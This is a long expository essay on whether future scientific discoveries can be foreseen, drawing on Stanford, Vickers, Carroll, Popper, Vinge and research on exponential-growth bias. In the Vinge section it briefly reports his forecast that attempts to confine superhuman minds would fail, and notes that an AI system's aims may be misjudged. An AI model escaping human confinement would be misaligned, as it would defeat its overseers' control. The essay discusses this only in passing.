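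Stanford (2015) argues in *Catastrophism, Uniformitarianism, and a Scientific Realism Debate That Makes a Difference* that the great changes in how science works have made scientists more likely to miss alternatives, even though there are now far more people to think of them. Science became a profession, governments began to fund it through peer review, and projects grew very large. Each change gave scientists more reason to propose work that their colleagues already found plausible. If he is right, Fahrbach's growth curve, which is based on numbers of researchers and papers, is weak evidence of how varied their ideas are. Stanford compares the optimists to nineteenth-century geologists who believed that the Earth's great upheavals were over.

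Unconceived alternatives threaten some beliefs much more than others. We can easily imagine that physicists have missed the right account of dark matter, but can hardly imagine an overlooked theory in which blood does not circulate. In *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, Stanford himself finds that both sides of the realism debate have moderated their positions in response to the historical record, and that many on each side now share a set of commitments.

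#### Future-proof claims

Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, tries to identify particular claims that will last as long as science does. A claim passes his test if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He says no claim has ever passed this test and later been overturned. His examples of claims that pass include the evolution of humans from fish and the spiral shape of the Milky Way.

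Vickers's case in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* is most convincing where new instruments confirmed something scientists had already agreed on but could not yet observe. Geologists agreed that continents move before anyone could measure the motion directly. Scientists also agreed on the benzene ring and the double helix of DNA before anyone could observe them.

Vickers's test is harder to apply to the past, since nobody polled physicists in 1890. When a popular belief is overturned, a historian can usually find a few earlier doubters and say that agreement never reached 95 percent. In his book, Vickers considers classical physics as a possible counterexample and replies that its community was not diverse, because about 99 percent of its members were men. That reply would rule out the counterexample, but he needs to explain why including more women would have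 led to more doubt about Newton. Alai adds that Vickers does not fully explain why near-unanimous agreement should indicate truth, and in the end relies on its record so far.

Even if the test works perfectly, it only identifies claims that will last, and much may still be unknown. A biologist can be certain that humans descend from fish without having any idea how many discoveries in biology are still to come.

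### The laws behind everyday life

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, makes a bolder claim about fundamental physics. He thinks that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known. His argument has six steps:

1. At everyday energies, matter very probably obeys an effective quantum field theory, which is a theory of particles and forces that is accurate below a certain energy.
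2. Physicists already have such a theory, and it fits every experiment in the everyday range. This "Core Theory" combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity.
3. There are only two ways to change it: the known particles and forces could behave differently, or there could be unknown ones.
4. Any different behaviour large enough to matter would violate the basic expectations of such theories, and experiments limit it tightly.
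5. Unknown particles must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to affect everyday life.
6. So there is good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

Carroll thinks confidence in the Core Theory differs from earlier confidence in Newton because the Core Theory is an effective field theory, which comes with a stated range of validity. That range is set mainly by the energy with which particles meet. Newton's law of gravity had no stated range, so only experiments could show whether it failed for strong gravity, very weak gravity or high speeds. Experimenters have tested the Core Theory thoroughly up to about 10^11 electronvolts per particle. This is less than the Large Hadron Collider's total collision energy because each proton's energy is divided among its parts. Chemical bonds involve a few electronvolts, and even the nuclear reactions in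 the Sun stay below about 10^8, so both are well within the tested range.

The fifth step relies on a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, the mathematics that describes the bounce also gives the rate at which an electron and its antiparticle turn into a pair of the unknown particles when they collide. So if a low-mass particle affects ordinary matter noticeably, an accelerator can make it.

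Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked for undiscovered light particles by measuring how quickly the Z boson, a heavy particle, decays. Extra light particles would give it more ways to decay and so shorten its life. The result corresponded to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and three kinds are known. This rules out any other particle lighter than half the Z that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as a neutrino does. Neutrinos hardly interact at all. About 10^21 of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits an atom.

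Heavier particles could be out of an accelerator's reach, but they are unlikely to matter because there are so few of them nearby. Astronomers know roughly how much unseen matter there is, and if the particles weigh 10^11 electronvolts each, there can be no more than about three per litre of space near Earth. A new long-range force is also unlikely to matter. Experiments show that any new force acting over more than a tenth of a millimetre is weaker than gravity, and the gravity between two people is far too weak to feel.

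Carroll makes no claim about dark matter, black holes or the early universe, and he does not think that physicists are necessarily close to a theory of everything. Knowing the laws of atoms also does not help much with psychology or economics. He lists some ways he could be wrong. There might be forces that appear only when particles are arranged in a special way, such as in a brain. The outcomes of quantum measurements might follow a hidden pattern, or the world might not be entirely physical.

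The argument is most likely to fail at its first step, which assumes that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold at everyday energies. A framework that nobody has thought of could replace all three, but it would have to reproduce the tested results of the old one, as Einstein's theory reproduced Newton's. Carroll's claim is also better supported than Michelson's was. In 1894 physicists could not explain why the Sun had been shining for so long or what held a solid together. Today no known everyday phenomenon clearly conflicts with the Core Theory, although physicists have yet to explain several in detail, including some kinds of superconductivity.

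If Carroll is right, new fundamental physics will probably contribute little to technology. He thinks the pion, discovered in 1947, was arguably the last new particle or force that people put to practical use. Most of the particles still to be found will either vanish almost as soon as multibillion-dollar accelerators produce them or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate them.

Invention continued after 1947, even if particle physics has produced no usable discoveries since then. Engineers at Bell Labs built the first transistor that year. The laser, genetic engineering and nearly all of modern computing came later, and they all use particles and forces that physicists already knew about in 1947.

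### How much known physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer published a result that makes it possible to calculate the technological headroom left in computing. Erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform up to about 2.25 × 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. That is about 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, or 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison overstates the chip's inefficiency, because each operation passes through many logic gates and erases many bits. But even if each operation erases 10,000 bits, a deliberately high estimate, the chip still uses about 15,000 times the minimum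 energy.

Engineers may never close most of that gap with chips like today's, because a reliable computer needs signals well above thermal noise, and moving data around a chip also takes energy. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that ran reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results, could in principle use less energy than that, although nobody has built a practical one.

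The gap is even larger for energy. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about 4.6 × 10^7 joules. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10^13 joules, nearly two million times as much, because splitting a nucleus yields about 200 million electronvolts and a chemical reaction yields only a few electronvolts. Today's reactors extract roughly a twentieth of the full amount from each kilogram of fuel.

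People have known how to build power reactors since the 1950s, but nuclear plants still supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant and little from fuel, so a fuel with two million times the energy per kilogram does not make electricity two million times cheaper. Even when physical laws allow a large improvement, it sometimes makes little practical difference because progress was limited by something else.

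Other technologies have hardly any room left to improve. Large electrical transformers are already more than 99 percent efficient. The best silicon solar cells convert more than 27 percent of sunlight into electricity, and the theoretical limit for silicon is about 29 percent. That limit applies to one design, however. Cells that stack many materials, each tuned to a different colour of light, could in theory reach nearly 70 percent in ordinary sunlight.

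#### Large spaces of possible designs

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. If each of the roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth had tried a new one every second for four billion years, they would have tried about 10^47, or around one in 10^83 of the total. Neither evolution nor any laboratory could test more than a negligible part of the possibilities one by one.

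Most of these proteins are useless, but the number of useful ones could still be enormous. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about 6 trillion proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids, for any that would bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about one in 10^11 could. At that rate, 10^119 of the possible chains of 100 amino acids would bind ATP. Douglas Axe's 2004 estimate for a working enzyme was far lower, about one in 10^77, but even that would leave 10^53 working enzymes.

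The number of possible designs is a poor measure of how much room for improvement remains, because many of the working proteins could be slight variants that all do the same job. The room for improvement depends on how much better the best undiscovered design is than the best known one, and counting sequences does not measure that.

Natural enzymes suggest that the room for improvement varies a lot. Some already work about as fast as molecules can drift into them, so no redesign could make them much faster at the same concentration. Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, handles only a few molecules a second. Billions of years of evolution have not fixed this, and faster versions tend to be worse at telling carbon dioxide from oxygen, so part of the apparent room for improvement may be a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Biochemists could still find a way around it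 that evolution missed, since evolution has to proceed by small steps that each leave the plant alive.

If they are right, the same laws that leave room for better chips and enzymes also permanently rule out some technologies. Nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine or, as Horgan noted in his Edge essay, send matter or information faster than light. He calculated that a spacecraft travelling at a million miles an hour would take about 3,000 years to reach the nearest star system. Better engines could greatly shorten that journey, but it would still take more than four years as measured on Earth.

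## Why discoveries cannot be predicted in detail

Nobody can calculate what researchers will discover next year in the way an engineer can calculate, from known physics, how much energy a kilogram of uranium holds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting future discoveries scientifically is logically impossible. He was writing against Marxists and others who believed they had found laws that determine the course of history.

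### Popper's argument

The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out Popper's five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of history that yields such predictions.
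5. So people who look for such a theory are attempting something impossible.

Popper thought the claim that we cannot scientifically predict how scientific knowledge will grow was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a story he credited to Popper. Two people in the Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

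MacIntyre applied the point only to *radically new* concepts. Anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas and talk about a flying machine, so he did not count Jules Verne's stories of aircraft as an objection. This is a large concession, since many inventions combine things people already know about, as a mobile phone combines a telephone with a radio.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made step 2 true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now. A professor could similarly tell students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The reason is true, but the exam may have no questions they can't answer. Popper's logic likewise doesn't show that any important discoveries remain, and Horgan could accept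 it while still believing that scientists have made the main ones. The reason to expect unforeseen knowledge is that so much of it has turned up before, and the article expects this to continue.

Popper admitted that his short argument for step 2 was not a proof. In 1982 he published a longer argument that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. This leaves open whether one predictor can predict another's results. A modern chemist sent back to 1850 could predict much of the next century's chemistry, and an AI system far ahead of human researchers could predict their discoveries by making them first. But society as a whole, including its AI systems, has no more advanced predictor to rely on.

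MacIntyre also tried to reach Popper's conclusion through mathematics, but his argument fails. He imagined a program that picks out some unproved statements that will be proved within ten years. Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is provable. MacIntyre concluded that his imagined program is impossible, and that the future of mathematics is therefore unpredictable. But his program only has to be right about some statements. It could search for proofs and output each statement it proved, though it would then be making the discoveries itself, as Popper would expect. A mathematician can also guess which problems are close to being solved, and be right more often than chance, without having proved any of them.

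### Predicting a solution without having it

Even if step 2 is right, step 3 is too strong. Popper noted that he had ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. Some of the history that new knowledge does influence is also predictable, because different discoveries can have the same effect.

In 1949 three researchers in Boston found a way to grow the polio virus outside nerve tissue, which removed a major obstacle to a vaccine. A doctor in 1950 could reasonably have expected a vaccine to work and polio to decline, but couldn't have known whether a vaccine made from killed or weakened virus would succeed. Both did, and annual cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to about 1,300 in 1961.

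Some forecasts have included much of what was later discovered. According to Mises Wire, people foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. One of them, the engineer Alan Campbell Swinton, suggested in 1908 that cathode-ray beams could both capture and display the picture, which is roughly how television later worked. He admitted that nobody had a suitable transmitter.

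In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an element with an atomic weight of 72 and a density 5.5 times that of water. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886, and the actual figures are 72.6 and 5.3. Mendeleev could predict it because he already had the concepts and the pattern. He could not have predicted why the pattern existed, because the explanation depends on electrons and quantum mechanics, which were still unknown.

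Dates are easier to predict when researchers know what steps remain. In 1990 biologists planned to read the human genome in 15 years, and they finished in 13, apart from some difficult stretches. They already had a method that worked and mostly needed to make it cheaper and faster. By contrast, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. He knew that fusion was possible, because it powers the Sun, but nobody knew how many problems they would have to solve to build a working reactor.

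### Concepts that earlier people lack

Rescher thought that earlier scientists lack not only the answers later scientists find but also the concepts needed to understand them, just as the ancient swordsmith lacked the concepts to ask about carbon. An ancient Greek philosopher wouldn't have understood the half-life of californium, a radioactive metal, even if someone had told him what it was.

Atomic energy is a good test of this idea, because one scientist predicted it and another dismissed it. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times, and possibly a million times, as much energy as any chemical reaction. Soddy later speculated about what would happen if people learned to release this energy at will, and he discussed its use in weapons in *Science and Life* (1920). The physicist Robert Millikan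 replied in 1930 that it was "highly improbable" that people could tap any appreciable amount of it.

Millikan had good reasons. Precise measurements of atomic masses had shown that breaking up most common elements would absorb energy. The heavy radioactive elements do release energy, but nobody knew how to make them decay faster. Physicists could break up a nucleus by firing charged particles at it, but the nucleus repels them, so nearly all miss. In 1932 James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which can enter a nucleus without being repelled because it has no charge. In 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split uranium. If each split releases more neutrons, the reaction can sustain itself.

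Soddy was right about how much energy there was, which he had helped to calculate, but he didn't know how to release it. Millikan was right that every method he knew of would fail, but he wrongly concluded that all methods would. Stanford warns about this mistake in his work on unconceived alternatives.

A pessimistic forecast can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi told a colleague, Isidor Rabi, that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium released neutrons. Experimenters in New York and Paris showed it within a few months, and in 1942 Fermi's own team built the first reactor. That doesn't prove his estimate was bad, since events with a ten percent chance do sometimes happen. Unlike Millikan, who had treated the question as nearly closed,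 Fermi gave odds and changed his mind when the evidence came in.

In a comment on Scott Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that when people don't know how to do something, they feel as if they know it is a long way off. Atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible a hundred years before it arrived, and it still did five years before. Aaronson, a computer scientist, had guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", which now looks far too long. But if experts can't tell how far off a breakthrough is, optimists can't treat their doubts as evidence that it is near, since those doubts are still weak evidence that it is distant.

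### Detail against security

Rescher also pointed out that forecasters can usually make a forecast safer by making it vaguer. Someone who guesses that a tree is 25 feet tall can be quite sure it is between 20 and 30 feet and almost certain it is between 15 and 35.

Each detail added to a forecast of a discovery makes the forecast less likely to come true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that within ten years doctors will have a drug that halves the rate of decline in Alzheimer's disease. If such a drug has an even chance of acting on the brain's immune cells, the chance of getting one that works that way is 30 percent. If there is then an even chance that it will be a pill, the chance that the whole forecast is right falls to 15 percent. A vivid story about the future contains dozens of such details, so it is almost certainly wrong, even if its general outline is sound.

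The trade-off between detail and confidence applies to a fixed amount of evidence. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead with great detail and confidence because they have a good theory of how the Moon moves. Nobody has a comparable theory of how discoveries happen, and Popper's argument is a reason to doubt that anyone will have a complete one.

Rescher also made a bolder claim, that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is. He thought unpredictability was part of what made an innovation important. That fits relativity and quantum mechanics, which matter largely because they overturned what physicists expected, but it fits technology less well. The aeroplane and the polio vaccine changed a great many lives, and people had hoped for both long before they arrived.

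### What acceleration adds

Popper's argument does not depend on the pace of progress. It applied as well in 1800 as it does now, and it gives no special reason to expect the next few decades to be stranger than the last few. Acceleration does change how many calendar years people's expectations cover.

If the range of foresight is *R* years of progress and the compression factor is *c*, expectations remain useful for *R/c* calendar years. In the earlier example, a range of 20 years and a factor of ten gave two calendar years. The record of scored forecasts might provide a better estimate than the assumed 20 years, and the factor of ten needs separate justification.

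A sudden jump to ten times the old pace is unlikely, and a gradual rise gives forecasters more time at first. Suppose the pace doubles every year until it reaches ten times the old one, which takes about 3.3 years. By then, science has made about 13 of the 20 years of old-pace progress that a forecaster can usefully foresee, and the other 7 take another 0.7 years. A forecaster at the start of the rise would therefore have useful expectations for about four years, and one at the end of it for only two.

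Many plans take a fixed number of calendar years. At the old pace of progress, a student who starts a four-year engineering degree graduates after four years of progress, well within the range of foresight. If progress is ten times faster, the student graduates after the equivalent of 40 years of progress at the old pace, twice as far ahead as anyone could usefully see when the student chose the course. Power stations, mortgages and terms of office have the same problem.

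Acceleration also makes it less safe to ignore surprises. Suppose a field has one major unforeseen discovery every 25 years on average, at random times. At that rate, the chance of a decade without one is *e*^(−0.4), or about 67 percent, so a planner could reasonably hope to avoid them. If progress becomes ten times faster, the chance falls to *e*^(−4), or about 2 percent, and a ten-year plan has to allow for about four such discoveries.

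The division by ten applies only to forecasts that depend on discovery. The children who will start secondary school in 2035 are already alive, so faster progress in physics doesn't make a school planner's forecasts less useful.

### Minds cleverer than ours

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made a stronger claim than Popper. Under Popper's limit, people can still understand new ideas once they appear. Vinge thought that once minds more intelligent than ours are driving progress, we reach a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers, whose job is to imagine the future, increasingly felt "an opaque wall" across it. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

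Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weak superhumanity" and one that thinks better "strong superhumanity". To explain the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of experience, would ever reach a human insight.

Faster minds would raise the compression factor without changing the range of foresight. Better minds might also shorten the range, because their discoveries would be further from anything people would have thought of. If the range fell from 20 years of progress to five, then at a compression factor of ten, people's expectations would be useful for only six months.

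Aaronson doubts that AI could be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. What computers can compute has a ceiling, and above a fairly low threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower. If minds are like this, then even if a mind thought 10,000 times faster than we do, we could still understand history "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

This is a good answer to the claim that such a mind would be incomprehensible in principle, but it helps less with prediction. At Aaronson's speed, one day of the mind's thought would take a person about 27 years to follow, so the explanation would come long after the event. A person could also follow every step without understanding the result, just as a clerk could work through a chess program's calculations by hand without learning why its move was good.

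Games offer mildly encouraging evidence that people can come to understand discoveries they didn't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that professional commentators hadn't foreseen and at first took for a mistake. They later worked out much of what it achieved, and strong players began to study the program's style. Go has simple, fixed rules, though, so understanding a new science could be much harder.

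A better reply to Vinge is that a cleverer mind still has aims, and still faces physical limits and limited resources. Lifting a kilogram into low Earth orbit will still take at least 33 million joules, about the energy in 0.7 kilograms of petrol. An order sent from Earth to Mars will still take at least three minutes to arrive. A mind that wants to do anything on a large scale will need energy and materials, and will usually prefer to get them in ways that take less effort and fewer resources. Someone who knows its aims can therefore predict quite a lot about what it will do, even if they couldn't come up with its plans themselves.

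Cockroaches do well in human kitchens without understanding them, because avoiding light and staying near food happens to work there. The dodo evolved on an island without people and had no fear of the sailors who arrived in 1598, and within about a century it was extinct. So a crude model of a cleverer species can be good enough, but it can also fail completely when that species does something unprecedented. Predicting what an AI system will do from its aims has a similar weakness, because people may be wrong about those aims.

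Vinge also thought some features of a future with superhuman minds could be predicted. He expected that competition would make their development impossible to stop, that attempts to confine them would fail, and that they would exchange thoughts much faster than people can speak or write. He said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He made these forecasts about incentives, abilities and trends without claiming to know what the minds would discover.

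### What can be said in advance

Statements about the future of science and technology can be put in rough order, from the most secure to the least:

1. *Well-tested laws will hold where people have tested them.* Nobody will build a machine that creates energy from nothing.
2. *Limits calculated from those laws will hold too.* An engine that takes in heat at 900 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can't turn more than two thirds of it into work, whoever or whatever designs it.
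3. *Some aims will persist.* People will still want to be healthy and to pay less for energy. The aims of future AI systems are harder to know.
4. *Researchers will probably solve some well-defined problems.* This is a good bet when there is a known route to the solution, as with polio in 1950, and a much worse one when there isn't.
5. *Some solutions will arrive at roughly a certain time.* The estimate may be good to within a few years for a project like the genome, but it could be wrong by many decades for one like fusion.
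6. *A particular method will succeed.* Experts can compare the candidates they know about, but the winner may depend on a discovery still to come, as atomic energy depended on the discovery of the neutron.
7. *A new theory will have certain contents.* Here Popper's argument applies in full. A physicist can say that any successor to general relativity must give Mercury very nearly the orbit it has now, and can say hardly anything else about it.

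## How intuition and forecasts have fared

Popper argued that there are limits to what anyone could foresee, however well they reasoned. Step 1 of the argument about AI claims that, in practice, people judge the future by the recent pace of progress and so expect too little. Psychologists have tested something close to this in the laboratory, and several researchers have counted how many old forecasts came true. In the laboratory people usually guess too low, but the best-known sets of old forecasts were mostly too optimistic.

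### Exponential growth

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiments on exponential growth in 1975. In a typical problem, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and people had to estimate, without calculating, where it would stand five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. On problems like this, it was common for two thirds of the subjects to give less than a tenth of the right figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand made no difference.

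Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe these errors with a formula. If a quantity multiplies by *e*^*b* each year, people extrapolate as if it multiplied by α*e*^(β*b*), where β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account and α is a correction that varies from person to person. For someone with perfect judgement, both would be 1. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution example *b* is 1, so a person with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 would multiply 148 by about 1.22 five times and answer roughly 400.

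People extrapolate falling series much better than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht series that shrank by a fixed percentage each year. Among those who had to estimate a future figure, the best quarter got it about right, and the median student's β was around 0.6. Such a series soon levels off and can't go below zero, which leaves less room for error. A technology trend can often be stated as either growth or decline, such as the number of transistors a dollar buys or the price of a transistor, and people may extrapolate the price better.

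The way a growth rate is worded also affects people's forecasts. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 Swiss university students about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). One group learned that cases were growing by 26 percent a day and had to guess the number after 30 days. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. Adding 26 percent of the original 974 every day, without compounding, would give about 8,600. The other group learned that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median guess was 256,000. When cases doubled every eight days instead, most students in this second group no longer guessed too low. More than four fifths of all the students thought that most of the others had guessed too low.

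During the same month, real coronavirus cases were multiplying quickly. Participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent.

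The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman report in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) that more biased households borrow more and save less, even after allowing for many other differences. Their earlier paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, explains a quiz from a 1983 American survey of about 4,000 households. The interviewer asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and paying for it in twelve monthly instalments, then to guess the total cost and say what interest rate it implied. The most common guess at the total was $1,200, which looks like a rate of 20 percent. The true annual rate is about 35 percent, because the buyer pays the debt off gradually and on average owes only a little more than half of it.

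Fewer than 1 percent of the answers were exactly right, and more than 99 percent of the wrong answers were too low. Even if 20 percent counts as correct here, about 3,070 people answered below the simple rate and only 240 above it. But the answers were close to what credit cards charged at the time, so many people may have given the going rate without calculating anything. The quiz is therefore better evidence that people misjudge loans than that they misjudge growth.

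How much this matters for science depends on the growth rate and the period. The pollution index grew by about 170 percent a year, far faster than the pace of progress in Kurzweil's account, which doubles every ten years. At Kurzweil's rate, someone who assumes a constant pace will expect 10 years of progress over the next decade instead of about 14, and the error becomes large only over several decades. If AI made the pace double every year, the error would become serious within a few years.

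Another reason not to apply the experiments directly to science is that the experimenters told people, or clearly implied, that the growth would continue. Outside the laboratory it often doesn't. An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, so a low guess about its size a year ahead may be more accurate than a correct extrapolation of its early growth. The experiments show that people are bad at working out where an exponential trend leads, but they don't test whether science is following one.

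### The end of history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults, most of them recruited through a television show's website. In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered over the same decade of life. Across ages 18 to 68, those looking back reported more change than those looking ahead predicted. The result was similar for values, such as success and security, and for tastes, such as a favourite kind of music.

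The psychology writer Christian Jarrett objects in *“The end of history illusion” illusion* (2013) that the researchers should have followed people for ten years and compared their predictions with what happened, because people looking back might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues had foreseen this objection and used data on 3,808 other adults who had taken a personality test twice, roughly ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the figure for these adults was 0.52, compared with 0.51 from people's memories in the new study and 0.65 from their predictions. This suggests that the memories were about right and that people predicted too little change, but the comparison is rough because the two groups took different tests.

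Jarrett also relays the criticism that the researchers could mistake uncertainty about the direction of change for an expectation of no change. Someone who is sure they will change, but can't tell whether they will become more or less outgoing, would give their present score as their best single guess. To avoid this problem, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person", or would change, without asking in which direction. People still predicted less change than they remembered, so the criticism explains at most part of the effect.

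Forecasts of technology have the same problem. Someone asked to describe daily life in 2060 may describe something very like the present, either because they expect little change or because they expect a great deal and have no idea what it will be. A forecast that resembles the present is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster expects little change. To find that out, you have to ask them directly how much change they expect.

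In one part of the study, some participants said how much they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said how much they would pay now to see the band that had been their favourite ten years before. The first group offered 61 percent more. Jarrett points out that the second group knew things about their old favourites that the first group couldn't know about their current ones, such as whether the later albums were any good.

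Later research suggests that the illusion is narrower than its name implies. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but expected no further change in either respect. That fits psychologists' measurements, which show that people on average become more open until adolescence and then stay about the same for decades. An accurate belief about the average person could produce some of the same answers as an illusion. According to *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, people tend to expect their well-being to change but their personality to stay fixed.

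The illusion concerns personality, values and taste, and none of these people predicted anything about science or technology, so it supports step 1 only by analogy. The analogy is loose, because people can know their own past far better than they know the history of chemistry.

### Dismissing forecasts as absurd

Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* describes a mental shortcut that applies more directly to technology. People judge an outcome less likely the less it resembles what usually happens. This generally works, since most things that look absurd don't happen, but it fails in two main ways. People may give more weight to an outcome's oddness than to a law they know that predicts it, such as the law of buoyancy, by which a helium balloon rises. The ordinary pattern of events may also change, as Yudkowsky thinks it usually does over fifty years.

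Yudkowsky concluded that calling forecasts absurd had done worse over the past few centuries than saying "I don't know." His example is Lee de Forest, an American radio inventor accused of fraud in 1913 for telling investors that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years. De Forest's accusers called this absurd and deliberately misleading. In 1915 engineers at the telephone company AT&T sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

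Commenters replied that he was remembering a biased sample, because the absurd-sounding things that happened are famous and hardly anyone remembers the ones that didn't. One recalled reading a list of predictions from 1900 and being surprised that perhaps half were right, or as nearly right as the concepts of the time allowed.

The disagreement depends on how often absurd-sounding forecasts come true. Suppose someone calls ten unrelated forecasts absurd, meaning that each has a 1 percent chance, and one comes true. She gave that set of outcomes a probability of 0.01 × 0.99^9, or about 0.9 percent. Someone who gave each forecast a 50 percent chance, as one way of saying "I don't know," gave it 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. She did about nine times better than he did, although a person who gave each forecast 10 percent would have done about four times better than she did. If two of the ten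 come true, she does about ten times worse than he does. Yudkowsky is right if more than about one absurd-sounding forecast in ten comes true, and to find out, someone would have to collect the forecasts without knowing the results.

### Whether people used to expect more

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, observes that people between about 1900 and 1970 seem to have believed in radical change more readily than people do now. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people might work fifteen hours a week. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill pressed the British government to switch the navy from coal to oil. Shlegeris suggests that recent experience explains the difference. A person who was fifty in 1945 had seen centuries-old empires collapse and cars, radio and tanks arrive. Most fifty-year-old Americans today have seen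 nothing so violent, and new technology such as the smartphone is easier for them to ignore than tanks were for people in 1945.

Some people objected that public figures still make sweeping predictions about AI, the climate or the end of democracy, and that a reader may dismiss these as hysterical while treating similar ones from 1920 as far-sighted. Others doubted that change has slowed and pointed to biology, where scientists had not sequenced a single human genome before this century. Such progress may be harder to notice because preventing a disease doesn't change most people's daily routines, whereas a washing machine saves hours of work every week. Some of the caution about predictions may also be sensible, since people in the 1950s and 1960s expected flying cars and robot servants and didn't get them.

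Opinion polls barely existed before the mid-1930s, so nobody can check what ordinary people expected in 1910, and Keynes and Churchill were hardly typical. If Shlegeris is right, though, people expect a lot after fast decades and little after slow ones, so low expectations aren't permanent. Kurzweil's "intuitive linear view" implies roughly the same thing. Extrapolating from the recent past would then sometimes lead people to expect too much.

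### Scoring old forecasts

In December 1900 the Ladies' Home Journal published predictions for the next hundred years by the journalist John Elfreth Watkins, who said he had consulted the most learned men in American science. He correctly predicted that newspapers would receive colour photographs by telegraph within an hour, that people would telephone each other across the world without wires, and that Americans would be an inch or two taller. He also predicted express trains running at 150 miles an hour. The Acela, the first American train to reach that speed in regular service, began carrying passengers in December 2000.

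Watkins expected too much in other cases, such as strawberries as big as apples and the extermination of mosquitoes. He also expected too little, predicting that Americans would live to fifty on average, when life expectancy was about 77 by 2000. He thought aircraft would be useful in war but would never compete with trains and ships for passengers. His list contains nothing like nuclear energy, antibiotics or the computer. Counting how many of a forecaster's predictions came true misses such omissions, which matter at least as much in judging whether the future can be foreseen.

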